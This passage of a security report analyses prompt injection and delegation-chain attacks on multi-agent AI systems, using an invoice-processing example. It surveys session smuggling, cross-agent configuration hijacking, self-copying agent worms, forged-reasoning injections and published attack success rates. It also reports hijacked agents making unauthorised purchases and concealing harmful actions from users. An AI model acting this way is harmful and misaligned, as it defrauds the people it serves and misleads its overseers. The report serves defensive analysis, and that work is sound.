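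Even under MCP's rule of one server per token, someone who steals the mail token can still read the mail. Binding the token to the program or machine that received it gives stronger protection, because a copy then fails elsewhere. This protection is only as reliable as the check on the machine's identity. In one of Dantuluri and Sundi's tests, a stolen token worked because the attacker could also present the victim's identity.

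Some servers require no token. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and others of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, which found that more than 40% exposed tools without authentication. Zhou and others also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, a common standard for issuing tokens, and found at least one authentication flaw in every one. These figures suggest that an attacker will often have an easier route than manipulating a model.

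### Instructions in a sub-agent's reply

A supervisor agent passes authority down to its sub-agents and reads their replies, so a malicious sub-agent can plant instructions in a reply and try to use the supervisor's permissions. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack of this kind in October 2025 and named it agent session smuggling.

The attack has three steps. An agent sends a normal request to a remote agent. Before returning the result, the remote agent sends further messages containing its own instructions or questions. It then returns the expected answer, so the exchange appears to have ended normally. A2A allows these extra messages so that a remote agent can ask for more information.

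Unit 42 built two demonstrations with a financial assistant that delegated research to a malicious research assistant. In one, the user asked for a briefing on AI market news. The research assistant asked a series of apparently harmless questions, and the financial assistant's answers gradually revealed its standing instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation, which included an investment portfolio. In the other, the research assistant's messages led the financial assistant to buy 10 shares that the user had not ordered. The research assistant still supplied the news summary, which is all the user would have seen in a typical consumer interface.

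Kolhe attributes the share purchase to a failure to narrow scope, saying that the research assistant inherited access to the buying tool. In Unit 42's account, however, the financial assistant made the purchase with its own tool after reading the research assistant's messages, so a narrower token for the research assistant would not have prevented it. A useful limit would have applied to the financial assistant, such as requiring it to get the user's approval before any trade.

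A remote agent may be able to influence the delegating agent before receiving a request from it. *One Agent to Rule Them All* identifies a weakness in systems that copy the text of an A2A agent card into the delegating agent's instructions, because whoever writes the card can plant instructions there. Unit 42 adds that the remote agent's operator can change the card after other companies have begun to trust it.

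Unit 42 says that session smuggling exploits trust between agents rather than a flaw in A2A. It had not seen the attack outside its own tests. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products that it recommends for defending against such attacks. Unit 42 thinks the risk is lower when one administrator controls all the agents, because the attack needs a malicious agent in the conversation. At the invoice company, an attacker would first have to take over the finance sub-agent or persuade the company to connect to an outside agent.

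### Rewriting another agent's configuration

One agent can take over another without exchanging any messages with it. Programmers often use several coding agents on the same project, for example to have one review another's code. These agents keep their settings and standing instructions in files, so an agent that can write files may be able to change another agent's settings or instructions.

In *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, a September 2025 post on Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed how an attacker could use GitHub Copilot to compromise Claude Code. An indirect prompt injection hijacked Copilot, which added a malicious tool server to Claude Code's configuration. When the programmer next used Claude Code, it loaded the altered settings and ran the attacker's code. Claude Code could then change Copilot's configuration.

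This gives the attacker a second agent and a way to keep control of both. Claude Code has no reason to treat its settings as hostile, because they are supposed to come from the programmer. In the invoice example, the orchestrator at least sends a task that someone could inspect, but here the handover is a change to a file, which the second agent may not act on until days later.

Rehberger had earlier found that some coding agents could be led to rewrite their own settings, and several companies responded by requiring the user's permission for such changes. Willison (2025) noted that this protection fails when another agent on the same machine can make the change. Kaplan reproduced the technique in March 2026 and found that it still worked even as agents became better at protecting themselves. A company with two agents that each guard only their own settings can therefore still be vulnerable.

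Rehberger reported his demonstration to Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Microsoft did not consider the issue severe enough to require an immediate fix, but said it might improve its protections. Rehberger recommends isolating each agent's configuration and requiring approval before an agent writes to hidden files, which usually hold these settings.

### Injections that copy themselves

If an agent can pass planted text to another agent as a trusted request, the text can include an instruction to forward it again, so an attacker needs to reach only one agent. Security researchers call this attack a worm, after older programs that copy themselves from computer to computer.

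An early example, Morris II, targeted email assistants that store incoming messages and retrieve old ones when they write replies. A poisoned message could enter the store, be retrieved later, and lead the assistant to include the attack and private information in the new email. The next recipient's assistant then stored that email. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Morris II was tested with 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant.

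Even at that rate, an assistant that wrote ten emails, each to a different assistant with the same weakness, would compromise two others on average, and the number of compromised assistants would grow. Real recipients use different software, and many have no such assistant. The experiment took place in a controlled system, and the paper presents it as evidence that a worm is feasible, not that one has spread through public email.

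*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a worm on OpenClaw, an open-source agent with more than 40,000 active installations. An infected agent writes the attack into its own configuration, runs it at every restart, and passes it to other agents in shared chat channels. The team ran 2,250 trials on an isolated network, using five language models and three ways of spreading the attack. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials overall, and in 82% of those where it spread through malicious skills in OpenClaw's marketplace.

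The worm travelled through as many as five successive agents. When a chain broke, it was usually because a model reworded the text while passing it on, until the copy no longer worked. Rewording limits worms that spread as text in messages, but it protects less when infected agents only recommend a skill, because the attack stays intact in the marketplace.

OpenClaw's sandbox, which limits what an agent can do to its machine, stopped the worm completely, but none of the public deployments that Zhang and colleagues examined had enabled the controls that would break the cycle. The worm's success rate therefore reflects how people had configured OpenClaw, and changing the settings could reduce it sharply. An adapted version had comparable success on Hermes Agent, which a different team developed, so the weakness is not unique to OpenClaw.

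A worm can also cross from one framework to another. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, sent one through three handovers between agents built on different frameworks, without adapting it to each, and used agents' trust in one another to reach higher privileges. They describe the pattern as

W(f, t₁) ≺ R(f, t₂) ≺ A(t₃),

where ≺ means "comes before". At time t₁ an agent writes the attacker's text to a file f. At t₂ the file's contents enter a model's context, and at t₃ an agent takes a harmful action. Conventional security concentrates on who may write to important files. Zha and Wang argue that for agents the reading can be more dangerous, because the file does nothing until a model with powerful tools reads it. Some agents read certain files on a schedule to check for new work, so the second step may need no human action.

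Zha and Wang found 31 places in the three frameworks where such text could persist. The software loaded text from 26 of them as user text and from 5 as system text. The models followed the attack more often when it arrived as user text, even though developers train models to rank system text higher. Zha and Wang suggest that models treat user text as a command and system text as background. They withheld the exact rates while the frameworks' developers worked on fixes, so the size of the difference is unknown.

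### Sub-agents that outlast their supervisor

Suppose the user reads the orchestrator's summary, notices the strange invoice and closes the session. The orchestrator stops, but the finance sub-agent already has its task. It runs in its own loop and uses its own account, so it can still make the payment.

Surapani and colleagues use the term authorization decay for the broader problem of permission that was valid when granted but becomes outdated as the work continues. An expiry time on the token helps only partly, because a task may end long before its token expires. If the token expires too early, the agent has to obtain another in the middle of the task, perhaps with no record of why it needed the first. They suggest giving the task its own lifetime and withdrawing the agent's authority when the task is completed or cancelled.

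This form can begin without an attacker, when a sub-agent continues a task that the user has cancelled. It is useful to an attacker because stopping the hijacked agent no longer stops the attack. Surapani and colleagues describe the mechanism but don't measure how often it occurs. The nearest evidence is Dantuluri and Sundi's comparison, in which LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen had no built-in way to promptly revoke an agent's authority wherever the agent tried to use it.

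At the invoice company, one administrator can cancel the task, stop the finance sub-agent or suspend its account. Reid and colleagues point out that this direct control ends when a chain crosses into another organisation. The company can revoke credentials it issued, but a sub-agent that runs on a partner's servers and uses the partner's account will continue until the partner stops it.

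## Estimating how exposed an agent is

Knowing that these attacks exist does not tell the invoice company how much to worry about them. Its exposure depends on how often an injection succeeds against its agent, how many attempts attackers get, and what the agent can reach when an attempt succeeds. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, n the number of attempts, and L the loss that a hijacked session could cause. A first estimate is then:

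expected loss ≈ [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] × L

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. The formula treats attempts as independent and counts only one loss, although a false note in the agent's memory could cause several. It is still useful because the company controls some of these quantities far more than others. The company largely determines L when it chooses the agent's tools and credentials, and it can lower n by restricting who may write to the inbox. It has little control over p, which depends mostly on the model's developer.

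### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. To measure it, testers give an agent ordinary tasks, plant an instruction in the material it reads, and check whether the agent carries it out. The rate depends on both the agent and the attacks used. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to harden agents, tested a small model behind a filter called PromptGuard. The agent never followed one standard attack but followed another 31% of the time.

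Those attacks were static, meaning the testers wrote the text in advance and tried it once. In an iterative-adaptive attack, the attacker watches how the agent responds, revises the text and tries again, up to about 250 times per task in this study. Machine-learning researchers also use "adaptive" for an attacker who knows how the defence works, so a claim that a defence withstood adaptive attacks can refer to either kind of attack.

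Adaptive attacks vary in strength too. He et al. ran two automated searches against OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on the same 40 tasks, with nearly the same number of attempts. The search that dropped weak candidates early hijacked the agent on 50% of the tasks, while the one that kept a varied population of candidates hijacked it on 92.5%. Both used a small language model to write the attacks, so a better-equipped attacker might succeed more often.

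In 2025, Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Newer defences have done better in their designers' own tests. After He and colleagues hardened gpt-oss-20b, the stronger search succeeded on 10% of the tasks. On a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, it succeeded on 70% without a defence, 30% with the earlier defence SecOPD, and 5% with He and colleagues' defence.

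These results have two limits. With 40 tasks, even a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 7%. The searches also used their standard prompts, which were not tailored to the new defence, so they adapted to the agent's responses but did not use any knowledge of how its developers had trained it.

A low attack success rate can also come from an agent that does very little. PromptGuard discards all of any text it flags, including the part the user needs. Under one attack, it held the success rate to 0.24%, but the agent completed only 16% of its users' tasks. At the invoice company, such a filter would stop the payment but also lose the invoice. A high task completion rate doesn't prove that an agent is safe either, because it can complete the user's task and follow the attacker's instructions in the same session. The model with SecOPD completed 92.5% of its users' tasks in the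 test where attackers hijacked it on 30%.

Testers also use different totals to calculate success rates. Anthropic gives an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment and reports the percentage of all attacks that succeed, which was 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. VentureBeat points out that the share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeds is a harsher measure. That share can be much higher for the same attempts.

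### From one attempt to a hundred

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, it has a 99% chance of failure. For independent attempts, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. The same calculation gives these results for other rates:

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
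| 1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

When each attempt is unlikely to succeed, making the model ten times as resistant lets the company withstand about ten times as many attempts at the same risk. However, an attacker who can send email automatically may be able to cancel that gain with little effort by making ten times as many attempts.

The assumption that attempts are independent can be checked against published tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, for 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Gray Swan results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and VentureBeat gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. The table compares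 the measured rates with the rates expected if attempts were independent.

| Model | First attempt | Number of attempts | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

In every row, repeated attempts succeeded less often than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a test has 100 scenarios, and the attack always works in one of them and never works in the other 99. The average success rate for a single attempt is 1%. After 100 attempts at every scenario, the attacker has still succeeded in only one, so the rate is still 1%, not the 63% the formula predicts.

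More generally, if scenario i has its own success rate pᵢ, the average chance of at least one success in n attempts is the mean of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. This is never higher than the formula's result for the average rate, because each further increase in pᵢ adds less to the chance of at least one success. Differences between scenarios therefore lower the true figure. An attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next, which raises the figure, while a defender who notices the early failures and blocks the sender lowers it.

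The published average offers a single company limited reassurance because it covers many scenarios, including some where the agent nearly always resists the attack and others where it nearly always falls for it. The invoice company runs only one scenario, which could be either kind, so it has to test its own agent with its own tools and its own kind of email.

Attempts are also hard to count. A hostile email may amount to a new attempt each time a search returns it, because the model's choices can vary between runs. An attacker who writes to a thousand companies makes a thousand attempts, although each company sees only one. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, that attacker has a 63% chance of hijacking at least one agent.

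### What developers have measured

Developers report their tests in system cards, which accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, states that the model performed similarly to or better than Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

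Opus 5, from July, already had a low attack success rate. On Gray Swan's test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attacks on browser agents succeeded across 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers try, a true success rate of about 2% could still produce that result. Schneier on Security holds that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

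OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports two tests of indirect injection. The first used GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and counted individual attempts. Astra resisted 99.79% of them, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used this approach to train Astra, so the model may be better prepared for these attacks than for others.

For the second test, Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions. They covered coding, computer use and other tools, with aims such as stealing data and making unauthorised payments. The estimated success rate within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% against a version of Astra with safeguards and 27.0% against Sol. This outside test is probably the better guide to how Astra would handle an unfamiliar attacker.

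Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not reliable evidence that Astra is four times as easy to hijack. The results that Schneier on Security quotes put Sol at 20.0% within 15 attempts, while OpenAI puts it at 27.0%. Both figures come from the same testing company, which probably used different selections of attacks.

Changing the test can even reverse a ranking. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's own results for the three versions of GPT-5.6, and Schneier on Security gives Gray Swan's:

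| Version | OpenAI's indirect attacks, per attempt | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Luna was the most resistant of the three versions in OpenAI's test, but Gray Swan's attackers hijacked it more often than the other two. TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's percentages measure attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

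Exposure also depends on what the agent is doing. In the February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, attackers eventually succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The pattern has persisted in newer models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from October, largely matched Anthropic's leading models in coding and computer-use tests against adaptive attackers. On Gray Swan's test, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use.

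Safeguards around the model can change the attack success rate more than a new model does. In Anthropic's browser test, attackers hijacked Claude Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts with safeguards off and 0.5% with them on, according to VentureBeat. A company that builds its own harness may not get those safeguards. Unless it knows it has them, the rate without safeguards is the safer one to plan with.

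### Training on a larger pile of attacks

Developers lower these rates partly by attacking their own agents, collecting the attacks that work and training the agents to resist them. A study by He and colleagues tested whether a larger collection produces a safer agent, using two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

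The researchers then trained separate copies of the model on each collection and tested them against three attacks not used in training. They repeated this with a second model, Llama-8B, and used two training methods for each model. In supervised training, the model learns to copy correct behaviour the researchers recorded. In reinforcement learning, it acts on its own and receives a reward when it finishes the user's task without obeying the attacker. The table shows how many of 40 test tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked. The last column is for a third tool, which He and colleagues designed themselves.

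| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith had the larger collection for both models, yet training on it left the agent easier to hijack in three of the four set-ups. Most of the evidence comes from the first row, where the difference is eight tasks. The differences of one or two tasks in the other rows could easily be chance. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the team chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The numbers therefore come from a stress test on known weak spots and are a poor guide to how often ordinary use would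 go wrong.

The last column shows that a large collection did no harm in itself. PIPETTE's collection was the largest for both models, with 8,299 attacks against Qwen3-4B, and it produced the most resistant agent every time. He and colleagues attribute the difference in resistance to variety. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it can earn more reward by rewording that trick than by looking for another. PISmith and RL-Hammer both encourage variety, but they measure it by wording, so superficial changes can count as variety. PIPETTE gives a successful attack more reward if its strategy is not yet in the collection.

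To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, and grouped the descriptions into strategies. They then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well those strategies accounted for attacks from a separate collection. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.2, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.6. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a language model did the grading and the collections differed in size and in how the tools sampled them.

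Supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks also made Llama-8B worse at ordinary tasks, which the hijacking counts don't measure. With no attack present, it completed 40% of these tasks before training and only 15% after. Some of its resistance may therefore have come from giving up on tasks. PIPETTE's full training method avoided this drop on both models.

A developer's claim to have trained an agent on thousands of successful attacks is therefore weak evidence about p. It would be more useful to know how many different strategies those attacks used, how well the agent resisted attacks that were not in the collection, and how much ordinary work it could still do after training.

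### Demonstrations, criminal tools and field surveys

Laboratory rates help estimate p, but n depends on what attackers do, and most published cases come from researchers. Truong-Le and colleagues' review required only that an attack be designed to affect an agent, so its 284 entries are not a count of victims.

Within about ten days in July 2026, four research teams published ways to subvert AI agents (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). One team, from Manifold Security, found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, which lets Anthropic's model work inside a user's browser. Any other browser extension could imitate a user's click to trigger one of nine built-in tasks, and so have Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high in severity, and critical for users who had allowed Claude to act without asking.

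Manifold demonstrated a weakness but did not catch an attacker using it. The attack needs no planted instruction because the extension starts a task that Anthropic wrote, so it is closer to the confused deputy that Hardy described than to prompt injection. A model with a prompt injection success rate of zero could still be vulnerable, so the rates in system cards measure only part of an agent's exposure.

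Underhill (2026) reported in August, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents with indirect injection. This is a reason to expect n to rise, because such tools allow attacks by people who could not write an injection themselves. The existence of these tools does not establish how often anyone has used them successfully or how much money victims have lost.

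The security company Ox Security checked 542,207 open-source components that agents use for dangerous material between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The components included MCP servers, agent skills and packages from npm and PyPI, two large public software libraries. Of the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (malicious instructions in a tool's description), and 16% ran code during installation or loading. Of the flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, 0% ran code during installation or loading, and 44% contained instructions for agents to send data out.

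These percentages describe only the components that Ox flagged. Of the MCP servers it flagged, 22% contained such instructions, but without knowing how many it flagged, nobody can calculate the chance that a server picked at random is malicious. The survey also covers only what was available to install, so it does not show that any agent followed the instructions or that anyone suffered a loss. Ox is a security vendor, so it has a commercial interest in the problem appearing serious.

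The survey is more informative about which precautions would help. Of the MCP servers, 82% were malicious in the first version that Ox observed. Comparing a server's current description with an earlier one would not have exposed these, because there was no clean version to compare. Also, 67% of the servers ran on the publisher's own machines, where a customer cannot independently check the code.

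### An estimate for the invoice inbox

Suppose the invoice company expects 20 hostile emails a year and treats them as independent. If each has a 1% chance of hijacking the orchestrator, the chance of at least one hijacked session in the year is 18%. At 0.2% per email it would be 4%, and at 5% it would be 64%. All three rates are plausible given the published tests, and the figure of 20 emails is a guess, so the estimate is too uncertain to justify a precise budget for losses.

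The company can be much more certain about what a hijacked session could reach. It can list the tools and credentials of the orchestrator and of every agent the orchestrator can hand a task to. That list currently includes the ability to make payments from the company's bank account. Only a dishonest supplier could profit from these payments, and the most it could gain depends on the limit for a single payment and how many payments the sub-agent makes before somebody notices.

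If the company followed the rule David C cites and stopped the orchestrator from handing over tasks once it had read the inbox, a hostile email could no longer start a payment directly, whatever the values of p and n. The email could still distort the summary, for example by presenting a false invoice as one the user had already approved. The user might then order the payment, so somebody would still need to check the original invoice before paying it.

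## Whether either attack has a human analogue

Companies had ways to guard against staff approving and paying false invoices long before they used AI agents. How much of that experience applies to agents depends on how closely the new attacks resemble the old ones. One view is that prompt injection and delegation-chain abuse have no human analogue. If so, a company can learn little about its agents from how it protects and monitors its staff.

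### What might be new about injection

An accounts clerk who opens a supplier's letter knows that the supplier wrote it. The clerk's manager gives orders separately, so a demand for payment in the letter does not look like an order from the manager. A model receives orders and letters as one text and identifies who is speaking largely from the wording.

Ye and colleagues exploited this with an attack that is hard to imagine against a person. They wrote imitations of a model's own reasoning in which the model concludes that a request is acceptable. In one test, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send out a secret file. The command alone succeeded at most 2% of the time on all models but one, where it succeeded 26% of the time. With forged reasoning added, it succeeded 56% to 70% of the time on every model.

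The forged reasoning did not have to make sense. In a related test with harmful requests, absurd justifications worked about as often as plausible ones (60% and 63% of the time). When the researchers kept the argument but removed the style of the model's reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. A con artist has to tell the victim a believable story, but these models apparently treated the forged text as a conclusion they had already reached. All the models tested came from OpenAI, so the rates may not hold for other developers' models.

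Another reason to think injection is new is that attackers can reuse a text that works. Copies of a model have the same weaknesses, whereas two clerks may react differently to the same letter. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical texts that between them worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The 44 attacks collected against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

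However, an attack that works once may not work again. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which analysed an earlier competition, found that most attacks suited only a particular task and model, although a significant subset worked elsewhere with minimal changes. Dziemian and colleagues also found that an attack often failed when they repeated it on the model it had originally beaten. An attacker with a working text therefore has good odds across many agents, but no guarantee of success against any one of them.

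A third argument concerns behaviour. Employees who steal usually have a motive, such as debt or a grievance, and may act nervously, but a hijacked agent has no such motive and shows no nervousness. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan add in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, published on Schneier on Security, that people have an "interruption reflex" that makes them stop and think again when something feels wrong. A fast-food worker who is unsure about a strange request can ask the boss, whereas a model tends to proceed without asking.

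Schneier and Raghavan call the missing reflex a deficiency in engineering, which suggests that developers could add it. OpenAI has done so in at least one case. Its automated attacker found that a planted email could make the company's browser agent send a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, OpenAI says the updated agent detects this email and asks the user what to do.

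Hijacked agents also conceal their actions less reliably than the argument assumes. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave a final answer that hid it. When attackers got Gemini 2.5 Pro to take the action, its answer passed this check about 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. Some answers failed for other reasons, such as not misleading the user in the way the scenario required, but many attacks probably left a clue that an attentive user could have noticed.

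### What might be new about delegation

Valenzuela points out in *The Agent Identity Problem* that hiring an employee takes weeks, while a company can deploy or clone an agent in seconds. An orchestrator may also give a sub-agent its entire credential, whereas a manager would not normally share passwords with a new employee.

A request can also be passed on without its source, as happened when the orchestrator gave the finance sub-agent a task that did not mention the email.

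Surapani and colleagues give three differences between an agent and Hardy's compiler:

- The compiler followed fixed rules, while an agent's decisions depend on its prompt and can vary between runs.
- The compiler drew on its own authority and the user's. An agent system spreads authority across people, the company that runs the agent, the software, sub-agents and outside services.
- Tymshare's user named the billing file in an explicit command, while an attacker's request reaches an agent inside a document, an email or a tool's response.

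These differences are good reason to doubt that a remedy designed for the compiler would be enough for an agent, but they are poor evidence that delegation-chain abuse has no human analogue. An accounts clerk differs from the compiler in the same ways. A clerk's judgement varies, an office divides authority among many people, and requests reach the clerk in letters and emails.

### Older frauds with the same pattern

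In a forged payment order, a fraudster writes to a clerk in the manager's name and asks for an urgent transfer. The fraudster has no right to move the company's money, but the clerk does. The clerk is therefore a confused deputy, like the finance sub-agent when it pays an invoice nobody approved.

This fraud also weakens the argument that people can tell a letter from an order. They can tell when the letter is openly from a supplier, but a forged order succeeds because the clerk mistakes who sent it. Ye and colleagues found a close parallel in models. They framed the same planted command in 212 ways and measured how strongly the model treated each version as the user's text. The versions that claimed to come from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% on this measure.

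People often fall for such deceptions. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of research on agents and security, cites Verizon's finding that social engineering (manipulating people into giving away information or access) accounted for 17% of data breaches in its 2025 report. It also cites a study by Kim and others in which phishing emails written by AI agents had a click-through rate of 46.67%. Clicking a link is a smaller mistake than making a payment, so the click-through rate is not directly comparable with an agent's attack success rate, but it does show that having a person in the loop is far from a complete defence.

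Confidence tricks can defeat even the interruption reflex. Schneier and Raghavan describe online fraudsters who build trust over a long series of conversations before they take the victim's money. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026) studies similar frauds against coding agents, which first earn the agent's trust and then exploit it. *AgentPhishing* (2026) tests email agents with synthetic messages modelled on workplace phishing.

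One of Schneier and Raghavan's cases resembles delegation-chain abuse. In the 1990s and 2000s, a man phoned fast-food restaurants, claimed to be a police officer, and persuaded managers during long calls to strip-search their employees. He had no authority over anyone in the restaurant, so he used the manager's. An employee who obeyed the manager had no direct way to check whether the caller was a police officer.

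The law has also long dealt with people who delegate work entrusted to them. At common law, an agent is someone who acts for a principal, and generally may not appoint a sub-agent without the principal's consent. That consent can be implied, for example by trade custom. An agent who appoints a sub-agent with consent commonly remains responsible to the principal for the sub-agent's work, though the details vary between countries and contracts.

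In the invoice company's chain, it is unclear whether the user agreed to the handover and who answers for the result. These rules address both weaknesses, but they cannot make the orchestrator answerable. Nobody can usefully sue or dismiss software, so responsibility has to fall on the people and companies that built, configured or used it. Surapani and colleagues consider it an open question whose evidence should settle who is responsible when a chain crosses several organisations.

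### Whether injection is social engineering

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering specific to conversational AI and likens it to phishing. In December 2025 the company wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), early attacks could be plain commands on a web page, but the most effective ones now resemble attempts to deceive an employee. Its example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email looked like a follow-up to a meeting, with the harmful request placed among ordinary office tasks, and included a statement that the assistant was authorized to carry it out. The attack worked 50% of the time when the user had broadly asked the agent to research the day's emails.

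Dziemian and colleagues' results only partly fit this account. The most successful strategy in their competition was forged reasoning, which has no obvious equivalent in an office. The next two were telling the agent to stop thinking critically, and offering rewards or threatening punishment. The researchers class both as social engineering. The three success rates were close, between 4.0% and 4.3%, and the strategies often appeared together, so their ranking matters less than the mix of strategies used.

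The Decoder rejects OpenAI's comparison. It argues that phishing exploits human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in the model. People can learn to recognise phishing, but only the developer can repair the model. On this view, the comparison shifts responsibility to users or makes the flaw seem acceptable because people also fall for scams.

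The point about responsibility is strong. OpenAI advises users to give narrow instructions and check confirmation requests carefully, which leaves some of the work to them. The point about causes is weaker, because two attacks can have different causes and still call for the same precautions, and training has ended neither phishing nor injection. David C, who stresses that a model does not understand text as a person does, also recommends limiting what the model can do.

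OpenAI's comparison is most useful when it leads to such limits. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service employee who can issue refunds and whom some customers will try to deceive. The employer writes rules for the employee but also uses software to cap refunds, because it expects some deceptions to succeed. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a person would need in the agent's position and applying those. At the invoice company, a payment cap or a second approval would protect against both a deceived clerk and a hijacked finance sub-agent.

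### Which parts of the claim survive

The table compares each attack with its nearest human equivalent.

| | Forged order to a clerk | Prompt injection | Manager passes on a false order | Delegation-chain abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Clerk mistakes who is asking | Model acts on text from someone with no right to give the order | Employee trusts the manager | Sub-agent trusts the orchestrator or its credential |
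| Scale | One script, but people react differently | One text can work on many copies of a model | Limited by the number of staff | Software can quickly start more agents |
| Speed | Minutes to months | Often seconds after the agent reads the text | As fast as people act | Often seconds per handover |
| Warning signs | Doubt, questions, delay | Sometimes a clue in the final answer | Employee may question the order | Task may look routine and lack its source |
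| Accountability | Fraudster, and perhaps clerk or employer | Attacker, and perhaps developer or company running the agent | Caller, and perhaps manager or employer | The same parties as for injection, but harder to establish across companies |

Both attacks have human analogues. In each, someone without authority benefits from someone else's, as fraudsters have done for a long time. A hijacked agent has no motive to harm the company, but neither does a deceived clerk, so the right comparison is to an employee who falls for a fraud, and comparing the agent to a thief is misleading.

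Prompt injection differs in kind from deceiving people in two limited respects. People have no close equivalent of a model mistaking an outsider's text for its own reasoning, and no workforce consists of identical copies that share every weakness. Schneier and Raghavan also make a reasonable case that models are more gullible than people, but this is a difference of degree that newer models may narrow.

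Delegation-chain abuse in agent systems differs from its human equivalent mainly in speed and scale. Shared credentials and missing records of who gave an instruction are common in agent systems, but they result from design choices that a company can change. An office would have much the same problem if everyone used the manager's password and nobody wrote down who had ordered a payment.

### Monitoring agents like employees

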